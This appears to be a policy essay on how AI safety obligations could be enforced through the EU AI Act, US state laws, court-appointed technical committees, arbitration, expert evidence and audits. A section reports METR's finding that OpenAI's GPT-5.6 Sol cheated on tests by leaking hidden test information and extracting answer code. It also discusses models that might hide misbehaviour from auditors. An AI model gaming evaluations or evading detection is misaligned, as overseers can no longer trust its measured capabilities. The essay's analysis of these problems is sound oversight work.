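Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office handles these models directly, while other bodies enforce other parts of the Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

If officials suspected that a developer had barely tested whether its new model could break into computer networks, they would probably begin with a request for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, this is a binding demand that must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

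The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and provides for wide access. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The developer may object that an expert is not independent, but it cannot name one of its own, which it could do in arbitration.

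If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 of the Act also allows a settlement. The Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the developer and, if the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, make them binding and take no further action. If the developer breaks those commitments, the Commission can reopen the case. This process has some of the advantages of mediation, although the developer is negotiating with the body that could otherwise punish it.

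Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole evidence file, as long as they don't share its contents with the developer. The Commission can fine the developer only if it acted intentionally or negligently. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a misleading answer or a refusal to provide access to a model.

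The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, which means the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

The EU's Court of Justice can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces part of the preamble. The Court may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But in competition law and other technical fields, EU judges have often checked the Commission's complex assessments only for clear errors. If they do the same with AI, officials will in practice decide whether a safeguard was adequate, and the Court will mostly check that they followed the procedure and had evidence for their view.

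Outsiders have a small formal role. Businesses that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems may complain to the AI Office, and the Commission must let them express their views before it closes proceedings that began with their complaint. Campaign groups do not have this right, and neither does a hospital that uses the finished product.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission first used these powers in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on the 26th that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mondaq dates the requests to the 29th and describes two sets. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and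 the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Most recipients therefore apparently had to answer questions about copyright and transparency, not dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already briefed the Commission on their hacking incidents before its powers took effect, Euronext reports. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission followed up in November by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under the AI Act or ordered a model off the market.

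The European Commission has gone further under the Digital Services Act, the EU's online safety law, which allows fines of up to 6% of global revenue. In July it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million for not doing enough to stop illegal sales. At the end of August it classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until the end of December to meet stricter duties, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Those duties include removing illegal content and protecting minors, so enforcing them would seldom settle a dispute over a model's ability to attack computer networks.

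### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has much weaker penalties. A court can order a large developer to pay up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times as much. Only the attorney general can seek California's penalties, though employees can sue if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

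The attorney general might argue that a developer committed many violations, for example one for each day it left a safeguard out. No court has yet decided how to count violations. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the Commission's right to test a model, so the attorney general would have to rely on the state's general powers to demand documents and testimony.

New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which could in time give the attorney general better evidence. Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits, which would produce evidence that doesn't come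 from the developer alone. In each state, a public authority still has to decide whether to act on the evidence.

No lawsuit under SB 53 appears to be publicly known as of December 2026. The public can't tell whether the reason is confidential investigations, a lack of staff, a judgment that $1 million isn't worth the effort, or something else.

### Court-appointed technical committees

Most judges and government lawyers do not know how to test software. A court can appoint a technical committee to investigate and advise, while officials keep the power to bring a case and the judge keeps the power to decide it. American courts have done this in two large competition cases.

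In the first case, the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its monopoly in PC operating systems. A judge approved a settlement in November 2002 that required Microsoft, among other things, to disclose the technology other companies' servers needed to work with Windows. In the second case, a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. His final judgment of December 2025 requires Google to share data with qualified competitors and license some of its technology to them.

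| | Microsoft committee | Google committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three experts in software design and programming | Five, with expertise in fields such as software, AI, economics and data privacy |
| Selection | Each side named one, and those two chose the third | The parties nominated three, who chose the other two |
| Appointment | By the court | By the court |
| Access | Staff, documents, systems, buildings and source code | Documents, source code and algorithms |
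| Who pays | Microsoft | Google |
| Who can ask the court to enforce the judgment | The governments that sued | The governments that sued |
| Planned length of the main duties | Five years | Six years |

The selection looks like arbitration, but the Microsoft judgment, published by the US Department of Justice, let each side object to the other's nominees only over expertise or conflicts of interest, and the court settled any objections that remained. Members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year, and could not do so for two years after leaving. The federal government and nine states proposed Harry Saal, and Microsoft proposed Franklin Fite, according to IT World Canada. Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case* lists the third nominee, Edward Stritter, in January 2003.

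The committee had an office on Microsoft's campus and could interview any employee, but it could not order the company to do anything. It handled complaints from other businesses, reported to the governments every six months and had to tell them immediately if it suspected a breach. The judgment prohibited anyone from using the committee's findings as evidence in court. That may have encouraged Microsoft to be frank, but the governments would have had to prove a breach with other evidence.

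The technical committee in the Microsoft case had much more work than planned. According to Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search*, documenting Microsoft's technology was supposed to take nine months but took years. Microsoft had never documented it systematically, and some of the engineers who understood it had left. By 2006 the committee and its staff numbered 40. Microsoft's own staff on the project grew from 10 people to 800 by late 2008, partly because of a parallel European case.

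The committee turned general duties into targets that outsiders could check. For example, Microsoft had to deal with high-priority errors in its documentation within seven days and medium-priority ones within 17. These deadlines helped close hundreds of outstanding issues. The committee also built tools to test Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before release. A US Department of Justice filing shows that the parties extended the disclosure duties from 2007 to 2009, with an option to continue until 2012. The duties ended in May 2011.

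Arnao and colleagues regard the committee as a success. Some of them work for Google's competitors, which would benefit from strict supervision of Google, but they base much of their account on the parties' reports to the court. The evidence that the committee made Microsoft carry out its duties is fairly strong, though many critics thought those duties did little to restore competition.

The Google committee has begun slowly. MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) names its first three members as Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd. They were appointed on 21 January 2026, but negotiations over their contracts and confidentiality terms kept them from starting work until 30 March. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) says that by 4 May the parties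 had not agreed on terms for seeing Google's source code. A month after the committee asked to interview a Google employee about data security, Google had still not named the employee.

The judge later approved the last two members, a Yale professor and a technology executive, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. In June he ruled that Google deserved more information about the committee and predicted that future disputes could be resolved quickly, according to May (2026), *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. The delay does not yet amount to a failure, because the court had expected setup to take a year of the six-year term.

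A similar committee could monitor an AI developer as it carries out a promised safeguard, and its right to test products before release would be especially useful. But a court would normally appoint one only after finding a breach or approving a settlement, and by then the model might have been public for years. SB 53's remedy for breaking a framework is a fine, so in California a committee would probably require the developer's agreement or another law. A legislature could avoid some of the delay by writing the access terms into the statute and keeping a list of experts who had already signed confidentiality agreements.

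### When a foreign developer sues the state

A developer that loses before a regulator can usually challenge the decision in the courts of the regulator's country. A foreign developer may also be able to bring an investor-state claim, which moves the dispute to arbitration. The arbitrators normally can't strike down a safety rule, but they can order the state to compensate the company for damage to its investment.

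The developer would need an investment in the country, such as a data centre, and a treaty that protects that investment. It would also have to show that the state broke the treaty, such as by treating it unfairly or taking its property without compensation. The United States has no such treaty with Germany or France, so an American developer might try to invest through a subsidiary elsewhere. Philip Morris did this to challenge Australia's law on plain cigarette packaging, by putting its Australian business under a Hong Kong company. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse, because the company had reorganised when the dispute was already foreseeable.

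Philip Morris had a better legal basis against Uruguay, where it could use Uruguay's treaty with Switzerland. In 2010 it challenged rules that limited each cigarette brand to a single variant and required health warnings to cover 80% of the pack. It claimed about $22 million. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected the claim and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs, which had exceeded $10 million.

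The reasoning in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* would help a government defend an AI safety rule. The tribunal gave health authorities considerable freedom, and Uruguay had to show only that the single-variant rule was reasonable when the government adopted it, not that it had reduced smoking. This matters because an AI regulator would struggle to prove that a rule had prevented a disaster. However, one of the three arbitrators thought the single-variant rule was arbitrary, and later tribunals do not have to follow the majority.

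After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany reversed a recent extension of its nuclear plants' operating lives and set fixed dates for closing them. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company with stakes in German plants, began arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty in 2012 (*Vattenfall v. Germany*). It claimed about €4.7 billion plus interest. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies a total of about €2.4 billion, including €1.425 billion to Vattenfall, and Vattenfall dropped the case before the arbitrators had ruled on whether Germany had broken the treaty.

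The threat of an award probably strengthened Vattenfall's position. But Germany's Constitutional Court had already ruled in 2016 that parts of the closure law were unlawful because they did not properly compensate the companies. Three of the four companies in the settlement were German and were not part of the arbitration. The German court did not stop the closures either.

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, is closer to AI, although the company mostly makes basic chips, not the advanced processors used to train models. In September 2025 the Dutch government intervened to take control away from the owner, Wingtech. It argued that it had to keep sensitive technology and production capacity from moving to China, according to Techzine. China responded with export restrictions, and the Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November after receiving assurances that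 China would lift them, according to Wolters Kluwer.

Wingtech has nevertheless begun arbitration under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) puts the claim at up to $8 billion, while NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* puts it at more than $8 billion. Nexperia's sales in 2024 were about $2 billion. Legal experts doubt that Wingtech will recover the full amount, and as of early December 2026 no award was known.

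### Do these claims deter regulation?

Critics say that the possibility of such a claim discourages governments from regulating, even if they would win. This is hard to test, because a government seldom announces that it has dropped a rule for fear of arbitration. New Zealand came close to doing so in 2013, when it announced that it would require plain cigarette packaging but would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges against Australia. Parliament passed the law in 2016, after Philip Morris had lost. If an AI safety rule were delayed by three years, it could arrive after the models it was meant to control.

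Defenders reply that companies need protection from governments that use safety as a pretext. The American restriction that forced Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 took effect without any known hearing. Anthropic could not use a treaty against its own government, but a foreign developer in the same position might have no better way to get a neutral decision. States have also won somewhat more often than investors in the treaty claims that tribunals have decided.

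The risk that the threat of arbitration will deter a state from regulating depends heavily on the state. Uruguay defended itself against the tobacco company with financial help from Michael Bloomberg's charity, and $10 million in legal costs would matter to many small governments. Leading AI developers are worth far more than the company's business in Uruguay, so their claims could be much larger, though the EU as a whole would be harder to deter.

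States could reduce the problem by limiting what their treaties cover. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, lets its members exclude tobacco rules from investor claims, and a similar exception could cover AI safety rules. It should apply only to rules that treat foreign and domestic developers alike. Otherwise, a government could ban a foreign competitor's model in the name of safety, and the developer could challenge the ban only in that government's own courts.

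### Staff, access, delay and home advantage

The strongest practical objection to public enforcement is that regulators know much less than the companies they supervise. The Microsoft committee needed 40 people for one company's software, which changed more slowly than AI models do. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission launched an enforcement team just before its powers began, but the team has to cover dozens of developers. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing power a developer has used.

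Regulators also had trouble getting access to models until recently. In spring 2026, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but still could not examine it, while OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to a new model. The Decoder describes officials who depended on the companies' cooperation. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office would obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began. The AI Office now has those powers, which are much stronger than an arbitrator's. The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation using them, so outsiders do not know how well they work against a developer that resists.

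Appeals can take more than a decade. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for anti-competitive conduct in 2009, a lower EU court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2024. An appeal does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so an order to withdraw a model could take effect while the case continued. If the courts found the order unlawful years later, the developer might have no product left to restore.

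Officials and judges may also favour their own country's companies. Most of the leading American developers are in California, which has an interest in their taxes and jobs. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The US government has also pressed the EU over its rules for technology companies, which it claims single out American ones. The Commission replies that its digital laws apply wherever a company is based. The AliExpress fine partly supports this, because the company isn't American, but it isn't European either, so the fine doesn't show how the Commission would treat a European developer.

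The Nexperia dispute shows what can happen when each side turns to its own courts. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court imposed emergency measures on the company, which continued to restrict Wingtech's control after the Dutch government suspended its own order. Wingtech then sued in Guangdong under China's law against foreign sanctions, demanding full control of Nexperia and 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), according to the South China Morning Post. If the Chinese court agrees, Nexperia could face contradictory orders from two courts that have no authority over each other.

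## Can neutral experts establish the facts?

Whoever hears a dispute about an AI model will probably need experts to tell them what the model can do. Even competent and honest experts may be unable to give a single answer, as happened in June 2026 when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. But the model cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

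Suppose a contract requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 40 hours or more. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
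| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. The two sides could agree on everything the model did and still disagree about the duty, because the outcome depends on the scoring rule. The developer would say that a model that steals the answer has not done the work. The complainant would reply that the model might have managed the task without cheating, and that skill at finding bugs is part of the danger. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids that argument but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Under METR's standard method, a model that cheats more can get a lower score, which might keep its developer below the limit.

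Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so a finding about 40 hours would be largely an extrapolation.

METR instead used other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment may well be right, but OpenAI had supplied the scores, so a tribunal that adopted it would be relying partly on the accused company's own figures.

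### A protocol for the 40-hour duty

The parties could avoid much of this argument by attaching a test protocol to their contract or treaty. For the 40-hour duty, it might read as follows:

1. The laboratory tests the version that the developer intends to release, and the same model without its safeguards. It records a digital fingerprint of each, so that anyone can later check which model it tested.
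2. The laboratory keeps the tasks secret. At least 50 must take a skilled person more than 20 hours, and 20 of those must take more than 40.
3. An annex fixes the instructions to the model, the software through which it uses tools, its computing budget and the number of attempts.
4. Two reviewers decide, under a written definition, whether an attempt was cheating. If it was, the laboratory closes the loophole and repeats the task.
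5. If cheating still spoils more than a tenth of the tasks longer than 20 hours, the result is inconclusive.
6. The duty applies unless the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 40 hours. It also applies after an inconclusive result, until a new test succeeds.
7. Both sides' experts may examine the logs under confidentiality terms and report errors within five days. If they disagree, a second laboratory repeats the disputed tasks, and its result is final.
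8. The laboratory publishes its conclusion without needing the developer's approval.
9. A technical committee may replace tasks that have become too easy, but not for a model already under test.

The numbers are only illustrative, and building so many long tasks would be expensive. The third point is needed because METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The sixth determines who bears the risk of an imprecise measurement. Under it, METR's standard method would put GPT-5.6 Sol exactly at the threshold, because the upper end of its interval is 40 hours. A developer would prefer the duty to apply only when the lower end is above 40 hours. The duty would then not have applied to the model even if METR had left out the cheating attempts.

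The eighth point addresses a weakness that METR disclosed in its own evaluation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says this review was meant only to protect secrets and did not change its conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

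### Pulp mills and whales

Without an agreed protocol, a tribunal has to choose between competing experts. The International Court of Justice handled this badly in a dispute over pulp mills and somewhat better four years later in one over whaling.

Argentina sued Uruguay in 2006 over two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. Both governments submitted large amounts of scientific material with conflicting conclusions, and some of their scientists addressed the judges as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The International Court of Justice (2010) said it would have preferred these scientists to testify as experts, so that the judges and the opposing side could question them. But it did not appoint an expert of its own, and it saw no need to discuss how independent the parties' experts were. It found that Uruguay had broken its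 duties to inform Argentina and negotiate, but that Argentina had not proved its claims about pollution.

Two judges objected to the method, including Bruno Simma, who later chaired the drafting of the Hague Rules. In the *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010), they argued that a court cannot decide without help how best to model a river's flow or what causes an algal bloom. The majority had required Argentina to prove its case on such questions, which the judges could not fully understand. Article 50 of the Court's Statute would have let the Court commission an expert opinion at any stage.

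Al-Khasawneh and Simma also criticised the Court's use of *experts fantômes*, or phantom experts. A former president of the Court, Robert Jennings, had written that it fairly often employed mapmakers and other specialists without telling the parties. Parties cannot correct errors in advice they don't know the Court has received. The dissenters preferred the approach in an arbitration between Guyana and Suriname, where the tribunal appointed a hydrographer, told him which facts to examine, and let both governments comment on his report before adopting it.

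In the whaling case, Australia challenged Japan's Antarctic programme, under which whalers could kill up to 850 minke whales, 50 humpbacks and 50 fin whales. The whaling treaty permits killing for scientific research, and Australia said the science was a pretext. This time the experts appeared as witnesses, two called by Australia and one by Japan, and all three faced cross-examination and questions from the judges, according to Press (2016), in *Science in the Court!*. Japan's expert, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, acknowledged that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they calculated the number of whales they needed.

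The judges also made their task more manageable by asking whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated aims, rather than trying to define science. Japan's whalers had taken only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, as Darby reported in the Sydney Morning Herald, yet Japan maintained that the programme was still achieving its aims. The Court accepted that the activities were broadly scientific research, but it ruled against Japan after concluding that the evidence did not justify the programme's design and implementation, as ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* records.

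A tribunal could examine an AI developer's safeguards in the same way. Suppose a developer says 500 hours of outside testing are necessary to show that a model is safe, but releases it after only 40. The judges don't need to know the ideal amount of testing to see that the developer has not met its own standard. This approach works less well against a developer that promised very little.

The whaling case did not solve the problem of independence, because one of Australia's experts, Nick Gales, was chief scientist of the government's Australian Antarctic Division. The Court has since used its power to appoint its own experts, including two in 2016 to study a disputed stretch of coast between Costa Rica and Nicaragua.

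### Combining three kinds of expert

The parties' own experts often know the technology best, and each has reason to look for mistakes in the other's work. But judges who can't follow the argument may believe whichever expert explains it more confidently.

An expert appointed by the tribunal has no client to please. *Declaration of Judge Yusuf*, from the pulp mills case, argues that a report from such an expert gives the parties more confidence in a court's technical assessment. But judges may adopt the report without understanding it, so that the expert in effect decides the case. Under the Court's Article 50 procedure, the parties can comment on the report but, according to the two dissenting judges, have no right to cross-examine its author.

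A tribunal can also include a technical specialist as a full member, such as the engineer on tribunals under the Indus Waters Treaty. That member can notice an evasive answer during the hearing, while there is still time to ask another question. But if the specialist explains a technical point to the other members in private, the parties can't challenge it. The dissenters raised the same objection to phantom experts.

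In a thesis on the Court's use of experts, Lima recommends using both party experts, who are cross-examined, and court-appointed experts or assessors, who advise the judges but do not vote. In a serious AI dispute, the tribunal could appoint a laboratory to run the tests and let both sides' experts question its staff. A panel member with technical expertise could help the panel follow the evidence, but would have to raise any new technical point with the parties before the panel relied on it. For a narrow question, expert determination would be faster and cheaper.

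### Who has to prove what

Even good experts will sometimes leave a question open. The burden of proof then determines which side loses, and the standard of proof determines how sure the tribunal must be.

In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice held that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, rejecting Argentina's argument that a treaty meant to prevent pollution required Uruguay to prove its mill harmless. The Court also held that a precautionary approach does not reverse that burden, although the accused state should cooperate by providing evidence it holds. If the drafters of an AI treaty want a state to have to prove that a training run was lawful, they should therefore say so explicitly.

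The usual rule puts an accuser at a disadvantage when the other side controls all the evidence. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in its first contentious case. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain's main argument was that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. A witness said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav vessels, but he had not seen anyone lay them. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the Court rejected this argument because such a grave charge required more certainty.

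Britain also argued that, whoever laid the mines, Albania must have known about them. The Court refused to presume this merely because Albania controlled the waters. But that control made direct proof hard to obtain, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The circumstantial evidence was strong. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards British ships there five months earlier. After the minefield was found, Albania protested about the British minesweeping but not about the mines, and did not open an inquiry. The Court's naval experts calculated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours and brought the minelaying ships within about 500 metres of the shore.

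The first report by the Court's experts was not conclusive, so the Court sent them to Albania. On a moonless night, with both sides' experts present, they watched from a lookout point for a 27-metre motor vessel with its lights off. They could hear its engine from 1,800 metres away and see the vessel from up to about 1,900. The Court concluded that Albania must have known of the minelaying. An editorial comment on the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case*, observed that allowing such evidence had in practice shifted the burden of proof to Albania.

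A state accused of a secret training run would control the evidence in much the same way. Its accuser might have satellite images of a data centre, records of chip shipments, and signs that the site had drawn nearly full power for four months. But running an existing model for millions of customers might leave the same traces. Under the Corfu standard, the accuser would probably lose unless the accused state's refusal to open its records also counted against it.

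A treaty could require stronger proof for more serious consequences. Reasonable suspicion might be enough for an inspection, while an order to complete a missing test might require proof that a breach was more likely than not. Severe sanctions would need something closer to the certainty that the Court demanded for the charge against Albania and Yugoslavia.

### When a party refuses access

The Corfu case also shows why a treaty should specify what happens when a party refuses to produce evidence. The Court asked Britain for the orders given to its ships, and Britain withheld them, citing naval secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves showed. Commercial arbitrators can be stricter, because the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many tribunals follow, let them hold an unexplained refusal against the party.

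Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make adverse inferences when an AI company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite financial auditing standards in support. But under those standards, auditors who cannot obtain enough evidence mostly qualify their opinion or decline to give one, which is milder than presuming a breach. They also propose independent mediation when a company and its auditor disagree about access, which should settle many of these disputes before they reach a tribunal.

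If mediation fails, the tribunal should name the records it needs, explain why, offer a secure way to examine them and set a deadline. A developer that still refuses should lose on the point that the records would have settled. If it withholds the results of a promised test, for instance, the tribunal could infer that the model failed or that nobody ran the test, but not that the developer also lied about its security. The contract should require the developer to keep the disputed version of the model and its logs so that the tribunal can still test the model.

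### Protecting secrets

A developer sometimes has a good reason to refuse to hand over material, such as a copy of a model's weights, which can be worth billions of dollars. The most obvious protection is for experts to work at the developer's premises on monitored computers and take away only their notes, after a check for secrets. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see a rival's confidential data but stay out of the business decisions it might influence.

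Working on the developer's premises creates a different risk, because the developer may be able to watch the tests and then train its next model on the tasks. Brundage and colleagues say a secure testing environment should prevent the auditor from taking the model and the developer from observing or influencing the test. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this on chips with a protected area for confidential computing, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

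A second method is to let cleared experts examine everything and report only a finding, such as "the training run exceeded the limit". This suits disputes between states, where one government might learn from a full report how to build what the other has built. If the secrets belong to the accused state, the method is fairer than it may appear, because the experts can show that state their full reasoning and withhold it only from the accuser.

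The method is much less fair when the evidence is the accuser's own intelligence, because the accused may lose without knowing why. British courts partly address this in national security cases with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. They generally can't discuss the evidence with that party, so they may miss an innocent explanation it could have given.

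Restricted disclosure, which the European Commission uses in its procedure for AI fines, relies on the other side's lawyers and experts not to share the evidence with their client. An international tribunal, unlike a national court, usually cannot punish someone who leaks, and a government might reward the leaker. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may also bar foreign nationals from seeing some technical information. A Chinese panel member, for example, might be unable to read an American developer's files lawfully. States that wanted an international panel would need to write an exemption into their own laws.

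### What an audit can establish

How far a tribunal can rely on an auditor's report depends on what the auditor was able to see. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear:

| Level | Typical length | Main access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an online interface; a few internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; concealment |
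| 2. Moderate | At least several months | Some internal workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Careless practices; selective reporting of test results | Hidden training runs; sustained concealment |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and detailed logs; relevant internal messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undeclared training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
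| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The authors very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the third and fourth. They thought the second level would be feasible by mid-2026 and that, with significant early investment, the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027.

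The level needed depends on the dispute. At the second level, auditors can use statistical signatures to check whether the model they examined is the one the public is using, which would have helped with Google's Deep Think. They can also repeat some of the developer's tests and check whether the developer followed its own release procedure. Investigating an accusation that a state is hiding a training run requires the fourth level, "treaty-grade". A tribunal set up today could therefore get fairly good evidence about whether a developer had kept a specific promise, but much weaker evidence that no secret project existed.

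Most existing assessments do not offer even the second level. Brundage and colleagues reviewed them in December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The assessments usually covered one model at one point in time and included little about how the company made decisions. Their terms were in confidential contracts. Developers took part voluntarily, so evaluators depended on their goodwill.

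METR had somewhat better access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). The company also answered a questionnaire and shared information about internal incidents. This access still resembles the first level more than the second.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If later models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide. A tribunal should therefore be wary of a developer that offers a clean report from a short audit as proof of innocence.

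### Finding experts without a stake

A panel for AI disputes would need at least four kinds of expertise. An evaluation specialist would judge whether a test measured what the parties claim, and whether the model cheated or hid its abilities. A hardware specialist would work out what a given set of chips could have trained in the available time. A security specialist would trace intrusions and look for altered logs. A lawyer would interpret the obligation and make sure both sides had a fair hearing. The panel could call in others, such as a biologist for a dispute about biological weapons.

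Few people have the technical skills to serve as neutral experts, and most of those who do have worked for the developers that would appear before the panel. Many also own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the audited company, but would let other team members hold disclosed shares. Some developers are still private, so a former employee may not be able to sell their shares quickly.

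Panel members should face a stricter rule than auditors because they decide the case. They should have no shares in any developer whose interests the ruling could affect, and no recent job with either side. But excluding everyone who had worked for a developer in the past five years would be excessive, because it would remove many of the people who understand current models. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving recent employees a narrow technical task under someone else's direction. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how the company's logs work without helping to decide whether it broke its promise.

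Disputes between states would narrow the choice of experts further. Staff of the American and British government institutes that test AI models have relevant experience, but China would be unlikely to accept them as neutral, and the United States would object to their Chinese counterparts. University researchers may look more independent, but some rely on developers for funding or access to models. The parties could agree on a list of experts in advance, as with inspectors, and publish each person's employers, shareholdings and funding. Experts from countries without a leading AI developer would be useful, but many would first need training and access to advanced models, which the states or developers would have to provide.

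## Can a ruling come in time?

Expert work of this kind can take weeks or months, and a developer can keep training its model in the meantime. Suppose State A says that a developer in State B has begun a 90-day training run that will exceed the two states' agreed limit, and State B denies it. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations, as in MIRI's draft treaty, and the developer is using 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At half their rated speed, the chips would pass the limit after about 28 hours. By day 90 they would have done about 77 times the permitted number of operations.

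No dispute procedure could prevent that breach, but a ruling could still keep the model from becoming much more capable and decide what happens to the copies the developer saves during the run.

### The case under four procedures

Assume A notices the run and complains on the first day. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, B would have to explain itself by day 5. If the treaty's council approved an inspection at once, inspectors could enter by day 6, when the run would be 7% finished and about five times over the limit. But the council has no deadline for deciding whether B broke the treaty, and if B has a seat, it can block the decision.

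The draft also has a quicker way to stop the chips without a finding of breach. If the technical staff conclude that they cannot verify what the chips in a data centre are doing, the operator must power them off. The staff could shut down a declared site this way within days of A's complaint. At a secret site, they would first have to find the chips. In either case, any council member can veto the staff's decisions.

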